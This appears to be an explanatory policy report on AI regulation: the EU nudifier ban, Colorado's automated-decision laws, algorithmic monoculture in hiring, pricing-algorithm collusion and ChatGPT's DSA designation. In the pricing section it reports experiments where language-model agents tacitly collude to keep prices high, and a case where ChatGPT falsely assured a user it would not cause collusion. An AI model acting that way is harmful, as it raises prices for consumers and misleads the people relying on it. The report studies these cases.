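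Counting from the Grok images also makes the delay look shorter. Mr. Deepfakes peaked in 2023, when legislators were still negotiating the original Act and could have banned nudification. Measured from that year, the delay is about three years.

Even so, the amendment is decent evidence in favor of use-based lists. The EU found a gap and prohibited the harm within a year of the scandal. But the conditions were unusually favorable. Journalists could count the images because they were public, and the victims could identify the tool responsible. The loss of entry-level jobs has no comparable moment when everyone can see the damage, and a slow-building harm may never produce the pressure that got this clause passed.

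The new clause is also narrow. If someone used the same account on X to make a convincing picture of a shopkeeper hitting a child, neither new point would apply, although the picture could spread in the same way and ruin the shopkeeper's life. Legislators would have to amend the Act again to cover that harm, whether they foresaw it or waited for it to happen.

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another provision or should instead have vigorously enforced the Digital Services Act. This is a strong point in X's case, because a general duty to look for risks already existed and might have led X to examine Grok before December 2025 if the Commission had enforced it. The case therefore counts against weak enforcement as much as against use-based lists.

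The argument is weaker for small sites. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Eight women were depicted outright, while 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages that put a link to a nudification tool beside their portrait or biography. The researchers conclude that most of the harm is on small and often offshore sites, where the Digital Services Act's strongest duties do not apply. The new ban covers these small nudification sites because it is based on use rather than reach and has no minimum number of users. Shultz and colleagues still want the EU to extend it to gateway sites, which link to the tools but do not necessarily run any.

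### The first days of the ban

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis and Shultz, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible from at least two EU countries on the day the ban began. Mantzarlis and Shultz had uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman to each of the ten. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), eight sites removed clothing, and six undressed her fully without payment. The only safeguard the two testers found was a box in which users confirm that they have consent. The leading sites drew more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). The test shows that most of these sites had not shut down or blocked European visitors in the four months since the law entered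 into force, though a first-day result is weak evidence of how well the ban will work in a year.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office share enforcement. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned a week earlier that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper enforcement framework. The Commission has asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they are doing to keep nudification apps from spreading. It is also taking comments on draft guidelines for the ban until January 8, 2027, so providers have to comply before they have the final version.

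The amended Act makes the Commission responsible for enforcement when an AI system is embedded in a very large platform, as Grok is in X. The recitals name the platform's own risk assessment under the Digital Services Act as the "first point of entry", but X's reports left Grok out. The AI Office can still open its own investigation without waiting for a better assessment from X.

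## Colorado's law on consequential decisions, and screening tools that share errors

The EU had to amend the AI Act to ban nudification because none of the uses listed in the Act covered it. Colorado's legislators defined regulated uses more broadly in a 2024 act, which would have applied to almost any AI tool that helped decide whether a person got a job, a loan, a home or something of similar importance. The National Law Review called Colorado the first state to put broad restrictions on private companies' use of AI. The legislators repealed the act in May 2026, before it took effect, and a narrower law replaces it on January 1, 2027.

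Both versions cover hiring software. But if many employers use the same tool, the same person may fail to get an interview anywhere, which is an interaction harm that no employer would notice in its own records.

### The 2024 act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined a "consequential decision" as one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a consumer gets education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on their cost or terms. A system was "high-risk" if, once in use, it made such a decision or was a substantial factor in making it. The act therefore depended less than the EU's Annex III on what a provider says its product is for. An employer who ranked applicants with a general-purpose chatbot could have made the chatbot high-risk, whatever its developer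 had advertised.

Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differential treatment because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. According to Plural's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a summary of the act, the law would presume that a developer had used reasonable care if it took certain steps, such as giving its customers a statement about the system, though the state could try to prove otherwise. Deployers also had to manage risks and write impact assessments, studies of what a system is for, what data it uses and how it might discriminate.

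Businesses criticized the risk-management and assessment requirements as too broad, according to *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), by the law firm Lathrop GPM. Governor Jared Polis had signed the act with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect. Legislators first postponed its effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

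### What replaced it

Polis signed the replacement on May 14, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) keeps the concept of a consequential decision and most of the list, but drops legal services. It applies to "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences such a decision, which means the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people.

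This trigger is still fairly wide. California's rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day, apply only if a tool substantially replaces human judgment. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, also points out that California exempts many smaller companies and Colorado does not. Colorado does exclude advertising, so posting a job ad on social media would not raise the problem that Ball and Ramakrishnan saw in the Texas bill.

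The new law exempts some general-purpose chatbots if their terms prohibit using the output in consequential decisions and nobody has marketed, configured or "intended" them for such use. The intention can be that of any "person", which could include a recruiter. If courts read it that way, a chatbot would lose its exemption when a recruiter used it to rank applicants.

The main change is that the reasonable-care standard and the impact assessments are gone, leaving mostly duties to inform people. Developers must give deployers documentation on a tool's intended uses, training data and known limitations. Deployers must post a notice that they use the tool. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's part in it, and to explain how the person can find out the tool's name, version and developer. The person can correct false information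 and ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and must not simply default to the tool's output.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

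The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by January 1 and issued an interim draft on October 6, promising in the cover letter to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw (2026) objected, in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that the promise does not bind future enforcement. The Chamber wants the rules to apply no sooner than twelve months after their final publication. The Chamber represents businesses that would have to comply, but it is right that the final rules will arrive very shortly before the start date.

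### xAI's lawsuit

A lawsuit by xAI, Grok's developer, also makes the enforcement date uncertain. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, xAI sued Colorado's attorney general on April 9, 2026, arguing that the 2024 act violated free speech, equal protection and other constitutional guarantees. The federal government joined on xAI's side two weeks later. It argued that deployers would adjust their systems until differences between demographic groups disappeared, and that this would itself be discrimination. The argument largely concerns duties that no longer exist, though xAI may amend its complaint.

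On April 27 a magistrate judge granted a joint request to suspend enforcement of the 2024 act. The order also covers any law that replaced the act in the same legislative session. xAI has 28 days after the final rules come out to ask for an injunction, and the attorney general cannot pursue any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court decides that request. If the rules come out at the end of December, xAI could file as late as the end of January. Companies could then ignore the new law for at least several weeks while it is in force, without risking a penalty under it. The docket showed no request for an injunction as of mid-November.

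### Ten employers and one screening model

Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if everyone plants the same crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes a job-seeker who learned that every firm he had applied to used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

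Employers that share a screening model are more likely to all reject the same person. Suppose ten employers each reject 30% of applicants, and everyone applies to all ten. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given person is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. If the employers use the same model with the same data and cutoff, all ten reject the same 30% of applicants. Each employer still sees a 30% rejection rate, so it has no reason to suspect a problem.

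Between these extremes, the result depends on how many separate models employers use. The table assumes that each model rejects 30% of applicants independently of the others, and that employers who share a model always make the same decision about an applicant.

| How the ten employers screen | Applicants whom all ten reject, per million |
|---|---|
| Ten separate models | 6 |
| Five models, each shared by two employers | 2,430 |
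| Two models, each shared by five employers | 90,000 |
| One model shared by all ten | 300,000 |

Separate models can also all reject many of the same applicants even if they agree only some of the time. Suppose ten models always reach the same verdict on one applicant in ten and judge everyone else independently, and each model rejects 30% of both groups. All ten would then reject about 3% of all applicants, or 30,000 in a million.

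However, employers can reject the same applicants for good reasons. Suppose each employer rejects 10% of the better-qualified half of applicants and 50% of the less-qualified half. The overall rate is still 30%, and the employers share no software, but all ten would reject about 490 applicants in a million, roughly 80 times as many as in the simple independent case. A high rate of rejection by every employer therefore does not prove that a shared tool is making mistakes.

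Monoculture may hurt employers too. In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modeled firms that hire from the same pool. The firms can end up with worse hires when they all use the same algorithm, even if it ranks candidates better than any one firm's recruiters, because nobody takes a second look at candidates the algorithm underrates. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) models a similar market, where every firm sees identical scores, and studies how firms could choose whom to interview to reduce the waste.

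### Records from one vendor

The best evidence from real hiring comes from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained records of about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people submitted to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The games measured traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the client's current employees from random people in its database by how they played. Applicants who scored below 0.5 got a "do not recommend". The researchers treat this as a rejection because a typical position attracted about 2,400 applications and nobody could review them all.

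Most employers had their own model, although 42 models were used by more than one company. But pymetrics stored applicants' results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days, so one bad session with the games could affect applications to several employers.

Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If the ten decisions had been independent and each had carried that risk, about 1 person in 6,000 would have been rejected for all ten. This comparison is rough because some positions were stricter than others, but the researchers also found more complete rejections than chance would predict. They calculated that an applicant would need to submit 25 applications to bring the risk of complete rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

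Part of the difference probably comes from the applicants themselves. Some may have played the games badly because they lacked skills that most of the jobs needed. People who applied ten times were also unusual, since the average was 1.24 applications, and some presumably kept applying because they kept failing.

Bommasani and colleagues also analyzed an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms. They found that applicants were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as they would be if firms decided independently. This suggests that pymetrics's screening differed from ordinary hiring. But the applicants were fictitious and broadly similar on paper, so firms would be expected to agree less about them than about real people.

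The researchers also ran every applicant through every pymetrics model, and each applicant got a recommendation from at least one. This counts against the strongest version of the worry, that a shared system shuts someone out of the whole market. But applicants have no way of knowing which of the 1,746 positions to try. When the researchers simulated people who applied more widely but not everywhere, some still got no recommendations.

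### Different language models, similar mistakes

The pymetrics data ends just after the release of ChatGPT. Employers can now screen résumés with language models from several companies, which could reduce shared errors if the models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do. They compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had guessed at random among the three wrong answers.

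Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. Employers who each choose the best available tool may therefore end up with tools that make errors about the same people.

The researchers then had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and simulated a market in which each firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, an applicant's chance of getting no interview would be 0.75 to the 20th power, or about 0.3%. If all the firms used one model, 75% of applicants would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, which is roughly what five or six independent firms would produce.

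The simulation exaggerates the problem somewhat, because every firm had the same job description. Real employers want different things, and some résumés were probably a poor fit for that job by any standard. For part of the sample, the researchers compared the models' ratings with their own and found that the ways the models differed from the human ratings were strongly correlated. But they acknowledge that such ratings are subjective.

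### Whether a shared model is worse than the recruiters it replaces

Human recruiters make mistakes and discriminate too. Bommasani and colleagues cite experiments that found discrimination against applicants with names such as Jamal. A shared model could be an improvement even if its errors all fall on the same people.

Suppose recruiters at ten employers, working independently, each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants, while a model shared by all ten employers would wrongly reject 5%. A qualified person who applies to all ten gets an average of eight interviews if the recruiters do the screening, and nine and a half if the model does. But the recruiters would almost never all reject the same qualified person, whereas the model would leave one in twenty with no interviews. Whether the model is better overall depends partly on how much worse it is to be unemployed for a long time than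 to get eight interviews instead of ten.

Peng and Garg, whom Kim and colleagues cite, make an economic argument that monoculture can also help applicants. They reason that employers using the same tool still have to fill about the same number of jobs. These employers make offers to the same favorites, who get more choice over where to work but can each accept only one job, so the remaining jobs go to others. On this view, a shared model changes who is hired and where more than how many people find work. That is a good reason to doubt that monoculture would leave large numbers of people unemployed. It is less reassuring for someone the model has misjudged, since the employers who still have vacancies will see the same low score.

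The pymetrics study did not measure whether the games predict job performance, so its data cannot show which kind of screening is more accurate or how many of the 4% were qualified.

### What the two Colorado laws would find

A pymetrics-style tool would probably have been high-risk under the 2024 act, and it would count as materially influencing decisions under the new one. The EU's Annex III also covers such tools, under employment. Classifying by application therefore catches them, but the duties in the two Colorado laws would reveal different things.

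The 2024 act was designed to find discrimination against groups, and the pymetrics data shows why it helps to look at one employer at a time. American regulators investigate when a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, which easily passes that test. But when the researchers looked at each position separately, 10.6% of the positions with enough data failed the test for Black applicants, even though pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model. An employer that carefully assessed its own hiring could have found such a failure, but a check of the vendor's overall figures would have missed it.

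The people who failed everywhere present the opposite problem, because the 2024 act covered the harm to them but did not ensure that anyone assessed it. An employer's assessment would not have found them, because the employer has no record of what the other nine decided. Because pymetrics gave each applicant a unique ID, it could have found them, but the act's duty of care for developers concerned discrimination, and someone who plays the games slowly may belong to no protected group. Legislators could have fixed this without changing what triggers the law, for example by requiring vendors with many clients to report how many repeat applicants fail every time. Bommasani and colleagues recommend greater transparency and more access for independent researchers, which could serve the same purpose.

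The new law does not require anyone to assess either problem. Rejected applicants can find out about a shared tool, because each employer has to provide the tool's name, version and developer on request. Someone rejected by ten employers could make ten requests and discover that they all used the same model. That would take persistence, and the applicant still could not make anyone change the score, because the right to correct information does not cover scores and predictions.

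Human review could do more, because it brings back some independent judgment. If all ten employers use one model and each reviewer overturns one rejection in ten, the chance that all ten of an applicant's rejections stand is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35%. The share of applicants rejected by all ten employers would fall from 30% to about 10.5%. This assumes that applicants request a review of every rejection and that the reviewers decide independently. A typical pymetrics position has around 1,000 rejections, so many employers would probably argue that reviewing them all is not commercially reasonable.

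Lending raises the same issue because many American lenders rely on the same few credit scores. Colorado's new law covers loans, but lenders that send the notices required by federal credit law can use them to meet the state's notice requirements. A borrower could learn why one bank refused a loan but would still have to work out that the next bank would use the same score.

Discrimination law still applies under both versions of the law. The 2026 act states that both developers and deployers can be liable under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws, in proportion to their fault, and it voids most contracts that would shift one's own liability to the other. The best-known American case against a vendor is Mobley v. Workday, in which a job-seeker says that employers using Workday's software rejected him more than 100 times. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let him pursue his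 age-discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. A younger applicant who was rejected just as often, for reasons unrelated to any protected characteristic, could not have joined that claim.

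## Rent-setting and pricing algorithms

If competing sellers use the same pricing software, or separate programs that behave alike, prices can rise across a market even though no program could have raised them alone. Similarly, when employers share a screening tool, they can all reject the same applicants. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) treats firms that buy the same pricing algorithm from one company as an extreme case of the "algorithmic monoculture" that worries researchers who study hiring.

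Laws that classify AI by use mostly do not cover this harm. Annex III of the EU's AI Act does not list setting rents or shop prices, though it does list pricing life and health insurance. Governments have instead relied on competition law, which regulates how firms behave toward one another.

### Two ways that software can raise prices

One way pricing algorithms can weaken competition between landlords is through a shared vendor. Competing landlords give a software company their private records of rents and leases, and its program uses the combined records to recommend a rent to each landlord. Economists call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the vendor as the hub. A landlord that knows its neighbors follow the same program's recommendations has less reason to fear that they will undercut it.

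Pricing algorithms can also keep prices high when sellers don't share a vendor. Each seller's own program tries different prices and keeps those that earn the most. The programs never exchange messages, but each can track what the others charge. They may learn that cutting a price only leads rivals to cut theirs, and so stop doing it. This is tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without agreeing to.

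Pricing software that reacts quickly can make it unprofitable to undercut a rival. Suppose two gas stations each earn $1,000 a day when both charge a high price and $600 when both charge a low one. A station that undercuts its rival earns $1,500 a day until the rival reacts, and then both charge the low price for ten days. If the rival takes ten days to react, the first station gains an extra $5,000 and then loses $4,000, so undercutting is profitable. If the rival's software reacts within an hour, the first station gains at most about $21 and still loses $4,000.

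### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

The best-known evidence for tacit collusion between programs is a set of simulations by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each of two programs could choose among 15 prices and remembered only what both had charged in the previous period. There were therefore 225 possible situations (15 × 15). For each one, the program kept an estimate of what every price would earn in the long run, or 3,375 estimates in all. After each period it revised the estimate for the price it had just charged:

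new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

Here α is the weight given to new experience (0.15 in the main experiment), and δ is the value of a dollar of profit next period compared with one now (0.95). The programs chose prices at random at first and experimented less over time.

The economists measured profit on a scale where 0% is what competing firms would earn and 100% is what a monopolist would earn. When two programs set prices, profit averaged 85% over 1,000 sessions. It was 64% with three programs and 56% with four.

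To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its own price by about 13% in response, and the two usually returned to the old price within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. When the economists set the programs to give much less weight to future profits (a δ of 0.35), profits fell to 16% on the scale. This suggests that the programs hadn't simply failed to learn how to compete, since they came close to competing when future punishment mattered little.

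The main weakness is how long the programs took to settle. With typical settings, they needed about 850,000 periods, which is eight years if a period lasts five minutes. Prices began to rise much earlier, but few firms would let a program experiment on real customers for even a fraction of that time.

Q-learning may also be unusually prone to collusion. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested seven other learning algorithms in a market where the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Of the 28 possible pairings, including each algorithm against itself, 25 ended near the competitive price. In the 2020 simulations, Q-learning programs with identical products still reached 77% on the profit scale.

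### German gas stations

The main evidence from a real market is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of German gas stations. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017. Germany publishes their prices, but nobody publishes which stations use the software, so the economists looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met the test, most of them in mid-2017.

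Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To allow for this, the economists used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a stand-in for encouragement from its headquarters, which does not depend on conditions at any one station. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the economists, summarize the results separately in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Adoption raised a station's margin, the difference between its price and its costs, by roughly 15%.

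The increase occurred only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with just two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted pricing algorithms, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none had. In a 2020 working paper, Assad and the same colleagues had estimated the increase at 28% where both stations in a pair adopted, with no change where only one did. On a margin of 10 cents a liter, a 40% increase is 4 cents, which drivers might not notice but which adds up across a country.

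Better estimates of demand alone don't easily explain this pattern, because stations without rivals should then have gained too. After all the stations in a market adopted the software, they also became quicker to match a rival's price cut but no quicker to match an increase, much like the punishment in the simulations. A weakness of the study is that the economists inferred adoption from pricing behavior. They also couldn't see whose software a station used, so the study does not separate the effect of a shared vendor from that of independent learning. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of the software in use.

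### Language models as price-setters

A seller can use a language model to set prices without a long training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4, a 2023 model, set prices in a simulated market similar to the one in the 2020 study. They instructed each agent in everyday language to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion. In each of 300 periods, an agent saw prices and its own sales from up to 100 past periods, wrote notes for its next turn and set a price.

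The economists compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. The first repeated that profit came first, and the second stated that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level of 1.47. The average price was 1.69 with the second version and higher with the first, which sometimes led to prices above the 1.92 that a monopolist would choose. A seller could easily write either version without suspecting that the wording would affect prices.

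The agents kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. When the economists replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, its price rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The average price was 1.79, or 22% above the competitive level, so the problem remained after two years of progress in the models.

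Other experiments suggest that this kind of collusion breaks down easily when sellers differ. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) built agents on DeepSeek-R1, an open model. They made some agents "patient" by telling them to maximize long-term profit, and made others short-sighted.

| Sellers in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues | Price above the competitive level |
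|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

These results suggest that a city with dozens of landlords, each using different software and data, should be fairly safe. But a popular vendor could remove much of this protection by giving them all the same data and objective, so the two ways of raising prices may reinforce each other.

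The way a firm sets up its pricing agent also affects prices. Bichler and colleagues found that language models kept prices high when they saw the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every period. Models that saw only a summary of past results and revised their pricing plan every 25 periods moved toward the competitive price when they faced a copy of themselves.

All of this evidence comes from simulated markets, and nobody has yet shown that language models have raised prices this way in a real one. Delta Air Lines has said it uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares, but Keppo and colleagues note that such uses are too recent for large-scale public data to exist.

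### The RealPage cases

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters filed a series of lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and managers. As the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) explains, the federal government sued RealPage in 2024 under Sections 1 and 2 of the Sherman Act. Section 1 prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and Section 2 prohibits monopolization.

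According to the complaint, which Common Dreams quotes, competing landlords agreed to share private information about rents and lease terms "to train and run" RealPage's software. The government also accused RealPage of trying to monopolize the market for such software. REBusinessOnline's *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software* also reports allegations that some features of the software limited rent cuts and that RealPage held meetings where competing property managers exchanged sensitive information.

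The Justice Department and RealPage announced a proposed settlement on November 24, 2025. It would stop the software from using competitors' private data when it recommends a rent. RealPage could still train its models on some private lease data, but CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent* reports that the data would have to be at least a year old. The software could accept recommendations automatically only if the landlord chose that setting, which could previously be on by default.

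RealPage would stop surveying landlords for private market information, according to ProPublica. The U.S. Department of Justice lists further conditions, including a court-appointed monitor and RealPage's help with the government's case against landlords. RealPage would pay no fine, and the terms would last seven years, or as few as four if the department decided they were no longer needed.

Several landlords settled separately. Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States* reports that LivCor, owned by the investment firm Blackstone, agreed to pay $7 million in penalties. In the renters' cases, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The settlements cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software at any time between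 October 2018 and November 2025.

None of these settlements followed a trial. The official website for the renters' settlements, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, notes that the defendants deny wrongdoing and that the court "has not decided who is right or wrong". No trial has established whether landlords make an illegal agreement when they give their data to the same program, or how much the software added to anyone's rent. A settlement with the government is not a legal precedent, as Mondaq points out, so another vendor could still argue that the same practices are lawful. The states may still get a ruling. In September 2026 they told a North Carolina court that RealPage's federal deal does not end their own claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

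The settlement also addresses data more than the shared software. Critics quoted by Common Dreams object that landlords could still fix prices using public data. Keppo and colleagues see their finding on unequal data as support for the government's focus on information-sharing, but their experiment only loosely resembles the settlement. They limited one seller's view of its rival's past prices, whereas the settlement would deny private data to every landlord and leave public listings open to all. If the landlords in a city follow the same program's recommendations, equal access to public listings might be enough to keep rents up. The experiments do not settle this because none simulated a rental market with a shared vendor.

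### Sellers who never agreed to anything

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies when firms make an agreement, whatever technology they use to carry it out. In the RealPage case, the government could point to contracts, shared data and meetings. Calvano and colleagues write that the programs in the 2020 simulations left "no trace whatever of concerted action". Clark and Ershov write that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own does not break competition law in most countries, because authorities look for communication between competitors and do not treat high prices alone as an offense.

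A firm may not know that its pricing software is colluding. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it would lead a seller to collude with others, and it answered that it would not. A cautious merchant who asked the same question and believed the answer could still end up charging collusive prices. They also quote Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Glad's remark suggests that prosecutors will expect companies to understand their pricing software. It leaves open what law a company has broken if its software only watched a rival's prices and responded.

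Extending the law to such cases would be awkward because people may lawfully do the same thing. Two station owners who watch each other's signs and avoid price cuts have not made an agreement. Calvano and colleagues explain that authorities tolerate this partly because they think people rarely manage it. That reason weakens if software manages it easily, although the economists had no direct comparison of programs with people.

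One advantage for investigators is that a court can order a company to hand over its pricing software and then test it. Some economists want authorities to identify and prohibit pricing rules that make collusion more likely, such as immediately punishing every price cut. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested in 2018 that if evidence of harm emerged, the law could require firms to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to an infringement. It also suggested extending liability to the companies that supply the software.

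Such tests would be harder than they sound. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes how prices can get close to the monopoly level without any threat of punishment, so an investigator who looked only for punishment would miss these cases. Collusion can also depend on who the rival is. When Calvano and colleagues matched their trained programs with new partners, profits fell from 85% to about 20% on the study's profit scale before recovering. An authority that tested a station's program against a standard opponent might therefore see little sign of collusion at first. For language models, Bichler and colleagues conclude that checking the model and its instructions is not enough, because the data it receives and how often it sets prices also affect the result.

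Telling a model not to collude is an easier remedy, but the evidence that it works is mixed. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such instructions. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) cites an experiment in which a ban in the prompt was unreliable, while an enforced rule worked.

### A gap in AI law, or a sensible division of labor

Leaving the problem to competition law seems mostly sensible when competitors share a pricing vendor. Investigators could demand documents from both RealPage and the landlords, the proposed remedy deals with the data that connected them, and nobody had to decide whether the software counted as AI. But the process took about three years from the first renters' lawsuits to the proposed federal settlement, and landlords had already been using the software for years.

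Adding rent-setting to Annex III would probably have achieved less, because the duties for high-risk systems start with one provider's product. In small German markets, margins did not rise when only some of the fuel stations adopted pricing software, so a test of one station's program might have found nothing to correct. Colorado's 2024 act, now repealed, would arguably have covered rent-setting because its definition of a consequential decision included the cost of housing. But the assessments it required were for discrimination, and software that raises everyone's rent by the same 5% does not discriminate, so the harm would have gone unassessed.

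Pricing algorithms that learn independently are a more serious problem because competition law's rules on agreements do not clearly cover them either. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulations, so it is hard to know how urgent this gap is. To investigate such cases, authorities would need to know what instructions a firm gave its software, what data the software received and what prices it set. The AI Act already requires automatic logging for high-risk systems, but its list of those systems does not include programs that set rents or gasoline prices.

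## ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine"

The AI Act's high-risk list covers a CV-screening program even if only fifty employers use it, but it can leave out a general chatbot with a hundred million users. The strictest duties in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) depend instead on the number of users. They apply to online platforms and search engines that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission brought a chatbot under these duties for the first time by designating ChatGPT a "very large online search engine".

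### What the largest services have to do

Providers count their own users. According to *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, search engines must publish a new average user count at least every six months, and the Commission uses these figures to decide which services to designate. It can also end a designation, as it did in May 2025 for the pornography site Stripchat. PPC Land (2026), a news site about online advertising, reports that Stripchat's extra duties lapsed four months later.

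The provider of a designated service has to look for systemic risks in four groups. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Group of risks | What it could mean for a chatbot that searches the web |
|---|---|
| Illegal content | An answer links to a shop that sells counterfeit medicine |
| Fundamental rights, including a free and varied press | Readers get their news from the chatbot's summaries, and newspapers lose the visits |
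| Public debate, elections and public security | Voters get the wrong date for an election |
| Gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being | A 14-year-old finds advice on extreme dieting |

According to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026), OpenAI will have to do this every year and before it launches any function likely to have a critical impact on these risks. It must then reduce the risks it finds. Independent auditors check its compliance each year, and the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide revenue. In May 2026 the Commission fined the shopping site Temu €200 million for failing to properly assess the risks of illegal products.

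Outsiders can also check a company's work. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that vetted researchers may request internal data to study systemic risks, and that other researchers may use the service's publicly accessible data. AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to study whether Google's AI summaries take visitors away from news sites. That would be an aggregate harm, since one reader skipping one article doesn't hurt a newspaper. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) cites research by the company TollBit, by way of the News Media Alliance, which represents publishers. The research found that people click through to sources 95.7% less often from chatbots than from ordinary search. Getting the data may take time, though. PPC Land reports that by the end of 2025 researchers had withdrawn six of their eight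 access applications to Germany's regulator.

### Whether a chatbot is a search engine

OpenAI had reported 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, more than three times the DSA's threshold. But designation under the DSA also depends on the type of service, and the Commission spent months on that question. In October 2025 a spokesman told reporters that language models might fall under the law but that officials had to decide "case-by-case", according to GDN Online.

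Article 3(j) defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and "returns results in any format". Vermeulen and Lemoine, of the Brussels agency AWO, argued in 2023 that ChatGPT would fit this definition once it could search the web. Verfassungsblog published a similar argument in February 2026, which included the point that the definition does not require a list of links.

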